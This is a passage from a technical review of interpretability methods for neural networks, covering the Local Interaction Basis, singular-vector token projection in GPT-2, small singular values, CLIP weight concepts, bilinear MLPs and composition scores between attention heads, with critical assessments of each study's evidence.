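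The two overlapping features from the previous section show what the gradients add. Their whitened coordinates were $(f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(f_1 - f_2)/\sqrt{2}$. Suppose that the next layer is linear and outputs $(3f_1, f_2)$. In terms of the whitened coordinates,

$$J = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 3 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J^{\top}J = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

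The eigenvectors are $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$, with eigenvalues 9 and 1. Rotating the whitened coordinates onto these eigenvectors recovers $f_1$ and $f_2$, and the scaling then gives $3f_1$ and $f_2$. So LIB finds both features, which PCA could not do. Unlike ICA, it doesn't require them to have any particular distribution.

LIB succeeds here because the next layer uses the features separately and to different degrees. If the next layer output $(f_1, f_2)$, then $J^{\top}J$ would be the identity and every rotation would be equally good. If it output $3(f_1 + f_2)$ and $f_1 - f_2$, LIB would return the sum and the difference. That may well be right, since this network uses the sum and the difference. A more worrying limitation is that two features that tend to occur together can't each have their own coordinate. LIB coordinates are always uncorrelated over the dataset, because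 rotating and rescaling whitened data cannot introduce a correlation.

Whitening also fixes a problem with the plain SVD of a weight matrix, whose singular vectors change when an analyst multiplies learned gains into the matrix. In the companion paper, Bushnaq and colleagues show that any invertible linear map of a hidden layer's activations, such as multiplication by gains, leaves their basis unchanged up to signs, as long as the weights compensate for the map. The exception is when eigenvalues repeat, as in the $(f_1, f_2)$ case.

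If every layer is linear, LIB makes each direction affect exactly one direction in the next layer. With a ReLU, the Jacobian differs between inputs, so a basis that suits one input may not suit another. Bushnaq and colleagues describe stacking the Jacobians as a guess at the best basis for the whole dataset, and have no proof that it gives the sparsest interactions. The method requires each layer to be a function of the one before, so in a transformer they join the residual stream and the current component's output into one vector. LayerNorm would connect every direction to every other through the variance it divides by, so they give that variance its own node.

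### The interaction graph

The LIB directions become the nodes of a graph, and the next step is to measure how strongly each node affects those in the next layer. Bushnaq and colleagues use integrated gradients, a way of dividing a function's output among its inputs. On input $x$, the contribution of direction $j$ to direction $i$ in the next layer is

$$A_{ij}(x) = \hat f_j(x)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F_i}{\partial z_j}\bigg|_{z = \alpha \hat f(x)} d\alpha$$

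where $F$ maps one layer's LIB coordinates to the next layer's. The integral averages the gradient while all the inputs grow together from zero to their actual values. The contributions to direction $i$ then add up to its value, provided that zero input gives zero output. To ensure this, they treat biases as weights on an extra input that always equals 1. For a ReLU layer a single evaluation is enough, because scaling every input by the same positive number doesn't change which neurons are on. The weight of an edge is the root mean square of $A_{ij}$ over the dataset, so positive and negative contributions don't cancel.

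To measure how sparse the interactions are, they ablate edges from smallest to largest until performance falls below a set threshold. Ablating an edge means computing direction $i$ as if direction $j$ were zero, while every other direction still receives the true value of $j$. The fewer edges a basis needs to stay above the threshold, the sparser its interactions. They use PCA as the baseline throughout. Finally, they use the Leiden clustering algorithm to look for modules, which are groups of nodes more strongly connected to each other than to the rest of the graph.

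### Modular addition

The first test was a one-layer transformer trained to compute $x + y$ modulo 113, so that $100 + 20$ gives 7. Earlier research had worked out how transformers usually do this. They turn the numbers into waves and give each possible answer $a$ a score that combines terms such as

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(x + y - a)}{113}\right)$$

for a few frequencies $k$. Each term is largest at the correct answer, and using several frequencies makes the correct answer stand out more. This is a convenient test case because anyone can run a Fourier transform on a direction's activations and see which frequencies it carries. Bushnaq and colleagues trained five models from different random seeds, and all reached 100% accuracy.

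LIB was better than PCA at leaving out directions that the model doesn't use. Bushnaq and colleagues inspected the first 25 directions between the attention layer and the MLP in each of five models, and counted those with incoming edges but no outgoing ones. They report 3 for LIB and about 14 for PCA, although their PCA counts by model add up to 15. Six of the PCA directions come from one model, but PCA had more than LIB in all five. They counted by eye and expect some false positives. The count also measures something LIB does by design, since step 4 removes directions with no effect on the next layer.

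To keep accuracy above 99.9%, LIB needed fewer edges than PCA across the attention layer in all five models, but across the MLP in only three. On one model, LIB needed 133 edges across attention and 82 across the MLP, while the companion paper's version, which uses gradients to the final output, needed 131 and 82. LIB was kept because the results were so similar and it takes less compute.

LIB directions were no easier to interpret by the measure available here. A good direction should carry a single frequency, at least before the attention layer, so Bushnaq and colleagues took the top ten directions in each layer and counted those for which one Fourier term explains more than 90% of the variance.

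| Single-frequency directions | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIB | 14 | 13 | 18 | 16 | 13 |
| PCA | 16 | 13 | 18 | 16 | 5 |

The totals are 74 for LIB and 68 for PCA, but without seed 4 they are 61 and 63. A paper that tested only the seed 4 model would have reported a large advantage for LIB.

The best-known picture from this work, an interaction graph of one modular-addition model, looks much tidier than these numbers. Its coloured modules mostly separate the model's three main frequencies, 49, 38 and 36. Bushnaq and colleagues write beside it that they cherry-picked this model from the five because it is the simplest and LIB works particularly well on it. They also tuned the clustering by setting Leiden's resolution parameter $\gamma$, which controls how finely it divides the graph, to 0.5 instead of the default 1. Apollo Research likewise labels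 the modular-addition graph in its summary a "cherry picked result".

The graph is also easier to read because it includes only the nodes and edges that the model needs for 99.9% accuracy, and because the width of an edge is proportional to the square of its weight, so an edge half as strong looks a quarter as wide. Both choices are reasonable for an illustration, but a reader who sees only this graph will overestimate how cleanly the method works. The appendix has graphs for all five models in both bases, with the unneeded nodes in grey. The modules in the other models are less distinct, and Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that their clustering does not find the frequencies reliably.

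### Animals and vehicles

LIB did better on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Bushnaq and colleagues trained five networks with two hidden layers of 60 neurons each. Such networks do poorly on this task, and these reached 46.6% to 48.4% accuracy, compared with 41% for logistic regression on the raw pixels. LIB needed fewer edges than PCA between every pair of layers in every network. About 25 edges per pair of layers kept accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original.

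The clearest finding was a direction that separates animals from vehicles. LIB found one in each layer, including the input pixels, where PCA spread the distinction over several directions. The usual measure for such a direction is AUROC, here the probability that a random animal scores higher than a random vehicle. Bushnaq and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.932 for the direction in the final layer and 0.946 for the network's output. LIB and PCA use the same axes in the output layer by construction, so the advantage over PCA must come from the earlier layers.

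The animal-or-vehicle label explained only 54% of the variance along the direction, so the direction might also do something else. One test replaced each image's value with the average for its true category, animal or vehicle, and accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. Some rise is unsurprising, since the replacement gives the network part of the answer. But the network already got the category right for 88.2% of images. If its accuracy on those images is about 54% (47.6/88.2), and the replacement brings the rest up to the same level, overall accuracy should also be about 54%, which is very close to the observed figure. The replacement therefore seems to have repaired most of the animal-vehicle mistakes without disturbing much else, which is good evidence that the network uses this direction as the label suggests.

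### Language models

On GPT2-small, a language model with 12 layers and a 768-dimensional residual stream, LIB found little besides token position. Position explains about 97% of the variance in its top four directions. One direction marks the first token, another grows steadily with position, and the other two oscillate as position increases. PCA finds very similar directions, so using gradients added little here.

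Bushnaq and colleagues then looked at other directions in the middle of the model. Feature 105 was somewhat interpretable: its highest values were mostly on the first token of surnames and brand names such as "Tupperware". They also showed three features drawn at random. Two had no clear meaning. The third, feature 304, had its most negative values on words about watching, but this pattern did not explain the rest of its range.

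Feature 109 shows how an explanation can go wrong. Most of its highest activations fall on the word "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card, and others fall on surnames beginning with H. Its lowest activations fall mostly on "cos" and similar tokens. Someone who saw only the top examples might label it a detector of names that begin with H. But Bushnaq and colleagues also sampled texts from four intervals between the extremes, and none of these patterns explained them. They conclude that the interpretation is probably wrong and that a few unusual texts dominate the extremes. They suggest taking more examples from the middle range and writing new prompts to test a label, as Liu and Han later did for ICA components.

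The interactions were not much sparser either. When Bushnaq and colleagues allowed the loss to rise by 0.1, a threshold they call arbitrary and relatively large, they could remove 80% to 95% of the edges in both bases. They could remove slightly more with LIB than with PCA in most MLP layers and some early attention layers, but the results were noisy. They didn't test a random basis for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the 80% to 95% is due to either method. The remaining edges across the attention and MLP layers were too dense to make sense of, apart from the strong influence of position on attention.

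LIB was consistently sparser than PCA in the attention and MLP layers of TinyStories-1M, a much smaller model trained on children's stories. Bushnaq and colleagues computed the Jacobians for that model's basis on 10 million tokens, compared with 512,000 for GPT2-small, so the better result could come from the smaller model or from the larger dataset. They did not rerun GPT2-small, because even raising the share of removable edges from 80% to 90% would not have made the graph useful.

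The paper concludes that LIB is promising on toy models but fails to reach its goal on language models. Apollo Research's summary is harsher, calling the work "mostly a negative result" and reporting no gain in sparsity on GPT2-small. The paper's claim that LIB gave more interpretable representations on the toy models is too generous, because the single-frequency counts don't support it, although the animal-vehicle direction does.

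Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that LIB failed because language models have more features than dimensions, which is called superposition. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't test it directly. Features that occur together would also cause trouble, even if a model had fewer features than dimensions. In the comments below the summary, a reader proposed another cause. When a softmax is saturated, meaning that one weight is almost 1, small changes to its inputs have almost no effect, so the gradients may miss an important connection. A member of the team doubted this, because averaging gradients along a path from a baseline had given similar results.

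### Whether to decompose activations at all

A broader objection applies to any method that looks only at activations. Such a method cannot tell which patterns the model uses and which are present only because they were in the data. Suppose a layer receives a number $x$ between 0 and 3 and has three neurons, $\operatorname{ReLU}(x)$, $\operatorname{ReLU}(x-1)$ and $\operatorname{ReLU}(x-2)$. The next layer adds them with weights 1, 2 and 2. The sum is 0, 1, 4 and 9 when $x$ is 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the network approximates $x^2$. If $x$ is spread evenly, the main principal component weights the neurons in the proportions 1, 0.77 and 0.28. It gives the most weight to the neuron that the next layer weights least, and nothing in the activations indicates that the next layer's weights are 1, 2 and 2.

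Sparsity doesn't solve the problem, because a sparsity penalty depends on how many latents are active, not on how later layers use them. Suppose that a model represents objects that are red or blue and square or round, and that later layers read colour and shape separately. A sparse autoencoder can describe a red square with two latents, "red" and "square", or with a single "red square" latent. The penalty favours the single latent, even though the model never uses that combination. The penalty can also favour separate latents. If three features from each of two groups are active at once, listing them separately takes six latents, while listing every pair takes nine.

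*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* makes the related claim that a model's features need not form a basis or dictionary for its activations. In the squaring network, one can read $x^2$ by projecting the activation onto a direction, but the activation need not be a sum of meaningful directions, because the rest of it may be a by-product of the calculation.

One defense of activation-based methods is that a decomposition can be useful without matching the model's own. Knowing that a model represents red squares is informative, and anyone who needs the effect of "red" can add up the effects of "red square" and "red circle". But the same argument applies to the raw coordinates of the residual stream, which describe the activations perfectly. If finding the model's features means recombining directions according to their later effects, activation-based methods leave most of that task undone.

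A stronger reply is that experiments can show whether a model uses a direction. The correction of the animal-vehicle direction is an example, and it required no theory about how features combine. Such tests can rule out directions that have no effect, but they are less good at showing that a direction is exactly right, because changing a direction close to the correct one would have much the same effect. Studying weights without activations is also limited, because the same weights could separate cats from dogs or safe requests from dangerous ones, and we can only tell which by looking at the inputs.

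LIB partly meets the objection. In the squaring network, the output's gradient always points along $(1, 2, 2)$, so LIB keeps that direction and drops the other two. The results on GPT2-small show that gradient information is not enough when a method must also fit every feature into a basis.

Later work has relaxed that requirement. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains one sparse autoencoder on an MLP's input and another on its output. Both use TopK, which keeps $k$ latents active per token, so at most $k^2$ entries of the Jacobian between them can be non-zero on a given token. The training loss pushes as many of those entries as possible towards zero. The resulting Jacobians were sparser in trained transformers than in randomly initialised ones, a comparison the LIB experiments did not include. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) presents a method that learns to split the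 weights, rather than the activations, into components.

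## Reading one weight matrix through its singular vectors

Learning a decomposition of the weights takes training. The SVD takes none: it splits any weight matrix into read and write directions without running the model on a single text. But each direction is just a long list of numbers, and someone has to work out what it means. The usual shortcut is token projection, which multiplies a residual-stream direction $v$ by the unembedding matrix:

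$$t = W_U\, v$$

The result has one score for each token in the vocabulary. If a layer adds $v$ to the stream and no later layer responds to it, the scores show which tokens the model becomes more likely to predict, leaving aside the final normalisation. Rotating the residual stream doesn't change the scores, because the unembedding undoes the rotation.

### From weights to words

Earlier researchers had projected the output weights of MLP neurons onto the vocabulary. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, extended the idea to every weight matrix in a transformer, working mainly on GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads. For an attention head they scored pairs of tokens,

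$$e_t^{\top}\, W_{OV}\, e_s$$

where $e_s$ and $e_t$ are the embeddings of tokens $s$ and $t$. GPT-2 uses the same vectors for embedding and unembedding, so a high score means that attending to $s$ pushes the model towards predicting $t$. The QK matrix gives a similar table of which tokens attend to which. With about 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries, and Dar and colleagues read the top 50 pairs.

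They picked a few of the 384 heads by hand and found word pairs related by gender, geography, spelling or part of speech. For the MLPs, they showed random neurons from the roughly 5% whose input and output weights gave overlapping word lists. In a broader test on 60 film reviews, the top words of each layer's most active weight vectors covered more of the top words of that layer's output than of a randomly chosen output. So the projections reflect something about what the model computes, at least on average.

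The vocabulary also gives separately trained models a shared set of coordinates. When Dar and colleagues projected the weights of two BERT models with different random seeds onto the vocabulary, each layer tended to match the layer with the same number in the other model. Without the projection, the matches looked random. We would expect this if the two models had learned similar layers in different coordinates.

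They also fine-tuned GPT-2 to classify film reviews and projected the changes in its weights onto tokens. Words such as "amazing" and "masterpiece" appeared for the matrices that read from the residual stream, but not for those that write to it. This result is harder to explain than their others, because token projection has a clearer meaning for write directions than for read directions.

### Projecting singular vectors

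Beren Millidge and Sid Black of the company Conjecture thought the headline examples of Dar and colleagues were cherry-picked. In a 2022 post on the Alignment Forum, they argued that most single neurons have no clear meaning under this projection and that singular vectors are much easier to interpret.

1. Take an OV matrix, or the input or output matrix of an MLP.
2. Compute its SVD.
3. Keep the singular vectors that have the same length as the residual stream. For an MLP's input matrix these are the read directions, and for its output matrix the write directions. An OV matrix has both kinds.
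4. Project each vector onto the vocabulary and read the tokens with the highest scores.
5. Do the same for the vector with its sign reversed.

The last step is necessary because the SVD doesn't fix the sign. Flipping the signs of both $u_k$ and $v_k$ leaves the matrix unchanged, so each singular direction has two word lists, and neither is the main one.

Millidge and Black's best examples come from layer 22 of GPT-2 medium. Head 10 covers writing and media. Its second singular vector corresponds to words about writing, the third and fourth to words about recording, the fifth and sixth to journals and newspapers, and the seventh to social media, especially Twitter. Head 15 covers groups and organisations, with one vector for musicians, theatre and film-makers and another for teams. Head 8 covers countries and cities, although one of its vectors corresponds to computer operating systems. Head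 3 has no overall theme, but its individual vectors have themes such as rain, dogs and killing. One of them corresponds to fire words in one direction and ice words in the other. Millidge and Black also show a less successful case, head 2, where some vectors correspond to punctuation and others look meaningless.

### Who decided that a list has a theme

The post's main claim is that about 70–80% of the top 50 singular vectors in the later layers are "highly interpretable". Millidge and Black judged this themselves. For the input matrices of GPT-2 medium's MLPs, they labelled 960 vectors, 40 in each of the 24 layers, in about six hours. They counted a vector as interpretable if roughly 70–80% of its list of tokens fitted one theme, and rejected lists that mixed several themes or were too vague. The share of vectors that passed rose almost steadily with depth.

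They then automated the search for themes with GPT-3. In a prompt presented as a verbal aptitude test, they asked what the words on a list had in common, allowing "nothing" as an answer. In a second prompt, they asked whether the proposed answer was right, and they counted a list as having a theme only if it passed both checks. They ran this on the first 30 singular vectors of every MLP input and output matrix in GPT-2 small, medium and large. The share of vectors with a theme often rose from 40–50% in early layers to 80–90% in later ones, and averaged about 70–80% in each model.

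Neither count reached the 50th vector, and neither covered OV matrices, where the fire, rain and newspaper examples come from. The two counts also differ. In the hand count, the first vector usually failed, the middle ones did best and the later ones did worse, while GPT-3's success rate was roughly the same at all 30 positions. Millidge and Black call this a major inconsistency. Part of the cause may be their GPT-3 prompt, in which one worked example lists "the", "and", "a", "in" and some punctuation, and gives "most of these words are prepositions" as the correct answer. A labeller that learns from this example will find a theme in the lists of common words that the human labellers rejected.

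They had no correct answers to check GPT-3's labels against, and sometimes preferred its label to their own. They acknowledge that GPT-3 was probably biased towards finding themes, which the second prompt only partly corrected. As a baseline, they applied the projection to random Gaussian matrices and saw no themes. But they reported no pass rate for these random lists under either kind of labelling, so the 70–80% can't be compared with chance.

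### Deleting a direction

A word list is only a guess about what a direction does. Millidge and Black tested the guess by subtracting one part of the SVD from the weights:

$$\hat W = W - \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^{\top}$$

On a prompt that strongly called for the word "fire", removing the "fire" direction from head 3 lowered the word's log-probability much more than removing other directions from the same head did, and removing the "ice" direction raised it. This is better evidence than the list alone, because a label that described nothing in the model would not have helped predict which word would become less likely.

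However, the effect was small, and deleting one direction from one head rarely changed the model's output. In the comments, the authors replied that changing the output is surprisingly hard because similar processing happens in many layers at once. This redundancy may well be real, but it makes the label harder to confirm. If other layers can replace most of what a direction contributes, removing it is weak evidence of how much the model normally depends on it.

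Another of their experiments suggests that the lists of top tokens leave a lot out. Millidge and Black built a search tool that turns a query, such as a set of fire words, into a vector and looks for singular vectors that point in a similar direction. When they used a singular vector's own top tokens as the query, the result had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the original, so the tokens account for about a quarter of the vector's squared length. The loss could come from translating the tokens back into the residual stream, as Millidge and Black suspect, or from leaving out the tokens further down the list.

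### Where the readings fail

The first singular vector of a head often contains only very common words or only very rare ones. Brown, who had applied the SVD to image networks, reported something similar for VGG-16, where the top direction tended to respond to a texture common to many classes, such as fur or hair. The direction that a matrix scales most strongly may simply be the one that is slightly relevant to all inputs.

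Themes are also scarce in early layers, and at about layer 5 of GPT-2 medium most vectors have none. The method was much less successful on QK matrices. Millidge and Black suggest that QK matrices mostly handle structure. An induction head, for instance, attends to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token, whatever that token is. Dar and colleagues did find readable QK patterns in heads they had chosen by hand, so the failure need not apply to every head.

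A subtler problem arises when two singular values are nearly equal. If they are exactly equal, one can rotate the two read directions within their plane, rotate the write directions by the same angle, and get another valid SVD of the same matrix. If they are close, a tiny change in the weights can have the same effect. Take

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.01 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.99 \end{pmatrix}$$

whose singular vectors lie along the axes. Changing each zero to 0.01 turns them by 22.5 degrees. The same change to a matrix with 2 and 1 on the diagonal turns them by only 0.6 degrees. A commenter raised this under the post, pointing out that nearly all the singular values in the plotted OV matrix seemed to be either about 10 or about 0. In that case the individual word lists would be almost arbitrary, and only the space they span would mean anything.

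The reply was that the plot was misleading because it continued past the 64th singular value. An OV matrix's singular values are zero beyond that point, and the sudden drop hid the differences among the first 64. A corrected plot showed those 64 falling roughly exponentially to about 0.6, with no two very close together. If the largest is near 10, as the commenter read it, neighbouring values differ by about 4.5% on average. That gap is large enough to keep rounding errors from mixing their singular vectors, but a disturbance of a few percent could still mix them. The input matrix of an MLP in the same model has 1,024 singular values, so they are probably much closer together. Adding a little noise to a matrix and recomputing its singular vectors would show which word lists are stable.

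Millidge and Black also ignored LayerNorm, and folding its learned gains into the MLP's input matrix first would give different lists.

### The smallest singular values

Both of Millidge and Black's counts stopped near the top of the spectrum. This makes sense if small singular values are leftovers from the random starting weights, and random matrix theory offers a way to check. The singular values of a large $m \times n$ matrix with independent random entries of standard deviation $\sigma$ and $m \le n$ almost all fall between

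$$\sigma\sqrt{n}\left(1 - \sqrt{m/n}\right) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sigma\sqrt{n}\left(1 + \sqrt{m/n}\right)$$

For a 1,024 by 4,096 matrix, the upper limit is three times the lower one. Training must have produced any singular value well outside this range. *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) compared matrices from BERT, Pythia-410m and Llama-8B with this prediction. Query matrices had many values above the range, while attention output matrices mostly stayed inside it. Several MLP matrices had values both above and below it. Only rectangular matrices can have values below the range, because the lower limit for a square matrix is zero.

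Staats and colleagues tested whether the outlying singular values were meaningful by comparing each read direction with the principal components of the activations that the matrix receives. In one MLP input matrix in BERT, the best match was above 0.5 at both ends of the spectrum and much lower in the middle. In a space of 768 dimensions, the best match expected by chance is a little over 0.1.

They also deleted singular values one tenth at a time from all of Pythia's matrices of one type and measured perplexity, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting text. Deleting the largest tenth raised perplexity most for every type. In the MLP matrices, though, deleting the smallest tenth raised it more than deleting some of the middle tenths. A small singular value can reflect that the model has learned to shrink a particular direction relative to the others.

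Millidge and Black found that MLP vectors stop having themes somewhere before the 100th. They suggested that either the network stores little meaning in the later vectors or token projection cannot show it. The perplexity results favour the second explanation, at least for the far end of the spectrum, although they come from a different model. A researcher who reads only the top 50 vectors of a 1,024-dimensional matrix sees about 5% of them and misses the whole group at the bottom.

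Staats and colleagues also argue that fine-tuning relies on the small singular values. Accuracy hardly changed when they deleted the smallest tenth from BERT before fine-tuning it to answer yes-or-no questions, but it fell sharply when they deleted them after fine-tuning. But only the first model was trained after the deletion, which could have repaired the damage, so the comparison doesn't prove that fine-tuning stored anything in those directions.

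A more direct way to study fine-tuning is to take the SVD of the change in the weights. *svd on weight differences for model auditing* keeps only the top singular direction of each difference matrix and uses it to look for behaviour that fine-tuning added. It reports success rates of 85–98% on test models trained on synthetic documents, but only 18–38%, close to the baseline, on models trained on transcripts. Evidently one direction can summarise the change from some kinds of training but not others.

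### Measuring the directions on a newer model

Later work treats singular directions as working parts of the network. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, split attention heads and MLPs into singular directions instead of analysing each as a unit. Xue and Andrzejak, in the 2026 conference paper *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, divide the MLPs of GPT-2 models into pairs of a "detector" direction, which responds to an input pattern, and an "effector" direction, which carries the output. They then estimate how much each pair contributes directly to a prediction, and claim to find the main pathways orders of magnitude faster than methods that train an auxiliary model.

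Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, tested token projection in Gemma-2-2B, a model with 26 layers. They added a write direction to the residual stream, recorded how the score of every token changed, and correlated these changes with the ones token projection predicts. For directions from MLP output matrices, the rank correlation was between about −0.03 and 0.07 in the first six layers, between 0.35 and 0.69 in layers 18 to 24, and 0.91 in the last layer. For directions from attention output matrices, it reached 0.75 in the last layer. In the early layers, an MLP direction's word list is therefore a very poor predictor of the direction's effect on the output. This fits the lack of themes in GPT-2's early layers, and it is a reason to distrust a neat word list from an early layer.

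Their other main result is less convincing. They argue that the SVD of a whole matrix misses important directions, and that cutting the matrix into blocks of columns and decomposing each block works better. They scored each direction by the average share of the layer's squared output along it, minus the share for a random direction. The block directions averaged 0.122 in the MLP of layer 12 and 0.383 in the attention output of layer 18, compared with 0.015 and 0.102 for the whole-matrix directions.

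The comparison is flawed because directions from different blocks can overlap and count the same output many times, while whole-matrix singular vectors are perpendicular, so their shares cannot add up to more than 1. With the default settings, an MLP matrix has 36 whole-matrix directions, which caps their average share at 0.028. The shares of the block directions in layer 12 add up to 4.4, so those directions must overlap heavily. Adding up the shares of the whole-matrix vectors shows that they cover about half of the MLP's output and 80% of the attention output in layer 18, which is not a poor result. Manvi and Tajreen, of the company Aquin Labs, also report that all 182 matrices passed their tests, but they set the pass marks themselves, and a rank correlation of 0.05 was enough to pass the steering test.

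The SVD gives at most 768 read–write components for each of GPT-2 small's 72 weight matrices. To get around this limit, *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) trains a decomposition with 6,144 components per matrix.

### Concepts in an image model

CLIP models place images and captions in one shared space, so that a picture of a dog lands near the words "a photo of a dog". Researchers can therefore label a direction in the image network with whole phrases rather than tokens. In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) folded the normalisation gains into the weights of a CLIP model, then took the SVD of each head's OV matrix in the last four layers, which gave 4,096 write directions.

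They rebuild each direction as a weighted sum of a few phrases instead of listing the nearest ones. The algorithm picks the phrase closest to the direction, subtracts the part it explains, and repeats the search on what remains. It also favours phrases similar to those already chosen, so that the result reads as one idea. For example, the first direction of one head in the last layer became "pink red", "red telephone", "scarlet reds" and two similar phrases. Another direction combined "two girls", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards", which suggests that it stands for pairs of things. A list of nearest phrases was just as coherent but rebuilt the direction poorly, so the list described only part of the direction. Millidge and Black found the same weakness when they turned token lists back into vectors.

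Gentile and colleagues' best evidence comes from Waterbirds, a test in which birds appear against the wrong background, such as a land bird over water. A language model read the phrases and chose the directions that seemed to concern backgrounds, and the researchers set the singular values of those directions to zero.

| Version of CLIP | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
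| Unedited | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| As many directions removed at random | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Whole heads removed, chosen from activations | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Background directions removed | 82.7% | 70.6% |

Removing directions at random made the model slightly worse, so the improvement must come from the choice of directions, which the phrases guided. The advantage over removing whole heads is small.

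The other edits did much less. Strengthening the directions relevant to a classification task raised accuracy by 0.3 to 1.0 percentage points on three datasets. Removing directions related to nudity and violence was meant to make the model retrieve safe content even when the query was unsafe. For unsafe text queries, the success rate rose from 29.3% to 29.5%, compared with 46.3% for a model trained for this purpose. Gentile and colleagues point out that their edited model beats the trained one on safe queries, but the unedited model does too. A correctly labelled direction may therefore have little effect on the behaviour its label describes.

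### Decomposing through the nonlinearity

All these methods read the matrices on either side of an MLP's nonlinearity separately, because the SVD of one matrix cannot describe what happens between them. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, avoid the problem by changing the architecture. A bilinear MLP computes two linear maps of its input and multiplies them entry by entry:

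$$m(x) = P\left[(Wx) \odot (Vx)\right]$$

Every output is then a weighted sum of products of two inputs. For any output direction $u$, one can collect the weights into a symmetric matrix $Q$ and split it into eigenvectors $q_i$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$:

$$u^{\top} m(x) = x^{\top} Q\, x = \sum_i \lambda_i\, (q_i^{\top} x)^2$$

This is exact for every input, and nobody has to run the model to obtain it. Suppose that an output is the product $x_1 x_2$, which is large only when both inputs are. Then

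$$x_1 x_2 = \tfrac{1}{4}(x_1 + x_2)^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}(x_1 - x_2)^2$$

so $Q$ has one positive and one negative eigenvalue of equal size. If only one input is active, the two terms cancel.

Pearce and colleagues found almost this pattern in a small model trained on children's stories. One output feature activates when a word such as "not" occurs with a negative idea, and it makes positive words more likely. Its two largest eigenvalues by magnitude were 0.62 and −0.66. The researchers say they cherry-picked this circuit, but they also report broader results from three language models. A single eigenvector predicted the strength of an active output feature with an average correlation of about 0.65, and for most features two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75.

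Pearce and colleagues found that bilinear layers matched the loss of ordinary gated layers at equal training time and did marginally worse on equal data. But a model that already has another kind of MLP must be retrained or fine-tuned before the method can be applied. The analyst also has to supply the output direction $u$. In a shallow image classifier, this can be the direction for a class, but in the language models they took it from sparse autoencoders, which they had to train on the model's activations.

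## Linking singular vectors across layers

Word lists probably fail in early layers because later layers read what an early layer writes and compute something new from it. One can learn what an early write direction does by looking for the later heads that read it. The virtual weights, which connect one head's output directly to a later head's input, give part of the answer.

### The composition score

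An earlier head can affect a later one in three ways. Its output can change the later head's queries or keys, which set where that head attends, or its values, which set what it copies. Elhage and colleagues measure these connections with composition scores. For queries, keys and values in turn, the scores are

$$\frac{\|W_{QK}'^{\top} W_{OV}\|}{\|W_{QK}'\|\,\|W_{OV}\|}, \qquad \frac{\|W_{QK}'\, W_{OV}\|}{\|W_{QK}'\|\,\|W_{OV}\|}, \qquad \frac{\|W_{OV}'\, W_{OV}\|}{\|W_{OV}'\|\,\|W_{OV}\|}$$

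The primed matrices belong to the later head, and $\|\cdot\|$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. Dividing by the norms keeps matrices from scoring highly just because they are large.

Elhage and colleagues computed these scores for a two-layer transformer without MLPs and subtracted the average score of random matrices of the same shape. They reported only one significant kind of link, in which the keys of several induction heads read from a first-layer head that attends mainly to the previous token. This made sense, because an induction head finds its target by the token just before it. They later discovered that a bug had made their code compute a different quantity, which responds strongly to this kind of link. The corrected diagram still showed the link but also more composition elsewhere. For instance, two of the induction heads also read from a head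 that attends to the last several tokens.

In larger models the scores are much noisier, and the SVD helps to explain why. Let the earlier head's OV matrix have write directions $u_k$ and singular values $\sigma_k$, and let the later head's matrix have read directions $q_l$ and singular values $\tau_l$. Multiplying out the product gives

$$\text{score}^2 = \frac{\sum_{k,l} \sigma_k^2\, \tau_l^2\, (q_l \cdot u_k)^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2\, \sum_l \tau_l^2}$$

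The squared score is therefore a weighted average of squared cosines, one for each pair of a write direction and a read direction. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 of each, which makes 4,096 pairs. Two random directions in its 768-dimensional residual stream have an average squared cosine of 1/768, so unrelated heads score about √(1/768) ≈ 0.036. If all the singular values are equal and one write direction exactly matches one read direction, while the others are random, the score rises only to 0.039, because the match is just one of the 4,096 pairs being averaged.

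### One write direction at a time

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, ran into this problem with GPT-2 small. Pairs of heads that were known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs. They therefore replaced the earlier head's matrix with one rank-one part of its SVD at a time. If $B$ is the later head's matrix, the score for part $k$ is

$$\frac{\|B\,u_k\|}{\|B\|}$$

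In the example above, the matching direction now scores 0.125, about 3.5 times the chance level. The singular value $\sigma_k$ cancels out, so a direction with a very small singular value can score as highly as the one with the largest. If we also split the later head into rank-one parts, the score is the absolute cosine between a write direction and a read direction.

Merullo and colleagues chose their pairs from a known circuit, a set of components that perform a task together. Wang and colleagues mapped this circuit in 2022 by running GPT-2 small on indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Inhibition heads read this signal and reduce a mover head's attention to "John", and the mover head copies the remaining name to the output.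 The mover head in these experiments is 9.9, meaning head 9 in layer 9, and a third number identifies a singular component. All three numbers count from zero.

Each of the four inhibition heads had one component that dominated its connection to the mover head. In head 8.6, for example, component 2 scored five standard deviations above the average. The duplicate-token head 3.0 fed the inhibition heads' values mainly through two components. But no component stood out in the connection between a previous-token head and an induction head's keys, which is the kind of link that Elhage and colleagues had found in their toy model. Merullo and colleagues report that the decomposition failed here and concentrate on queries and values.

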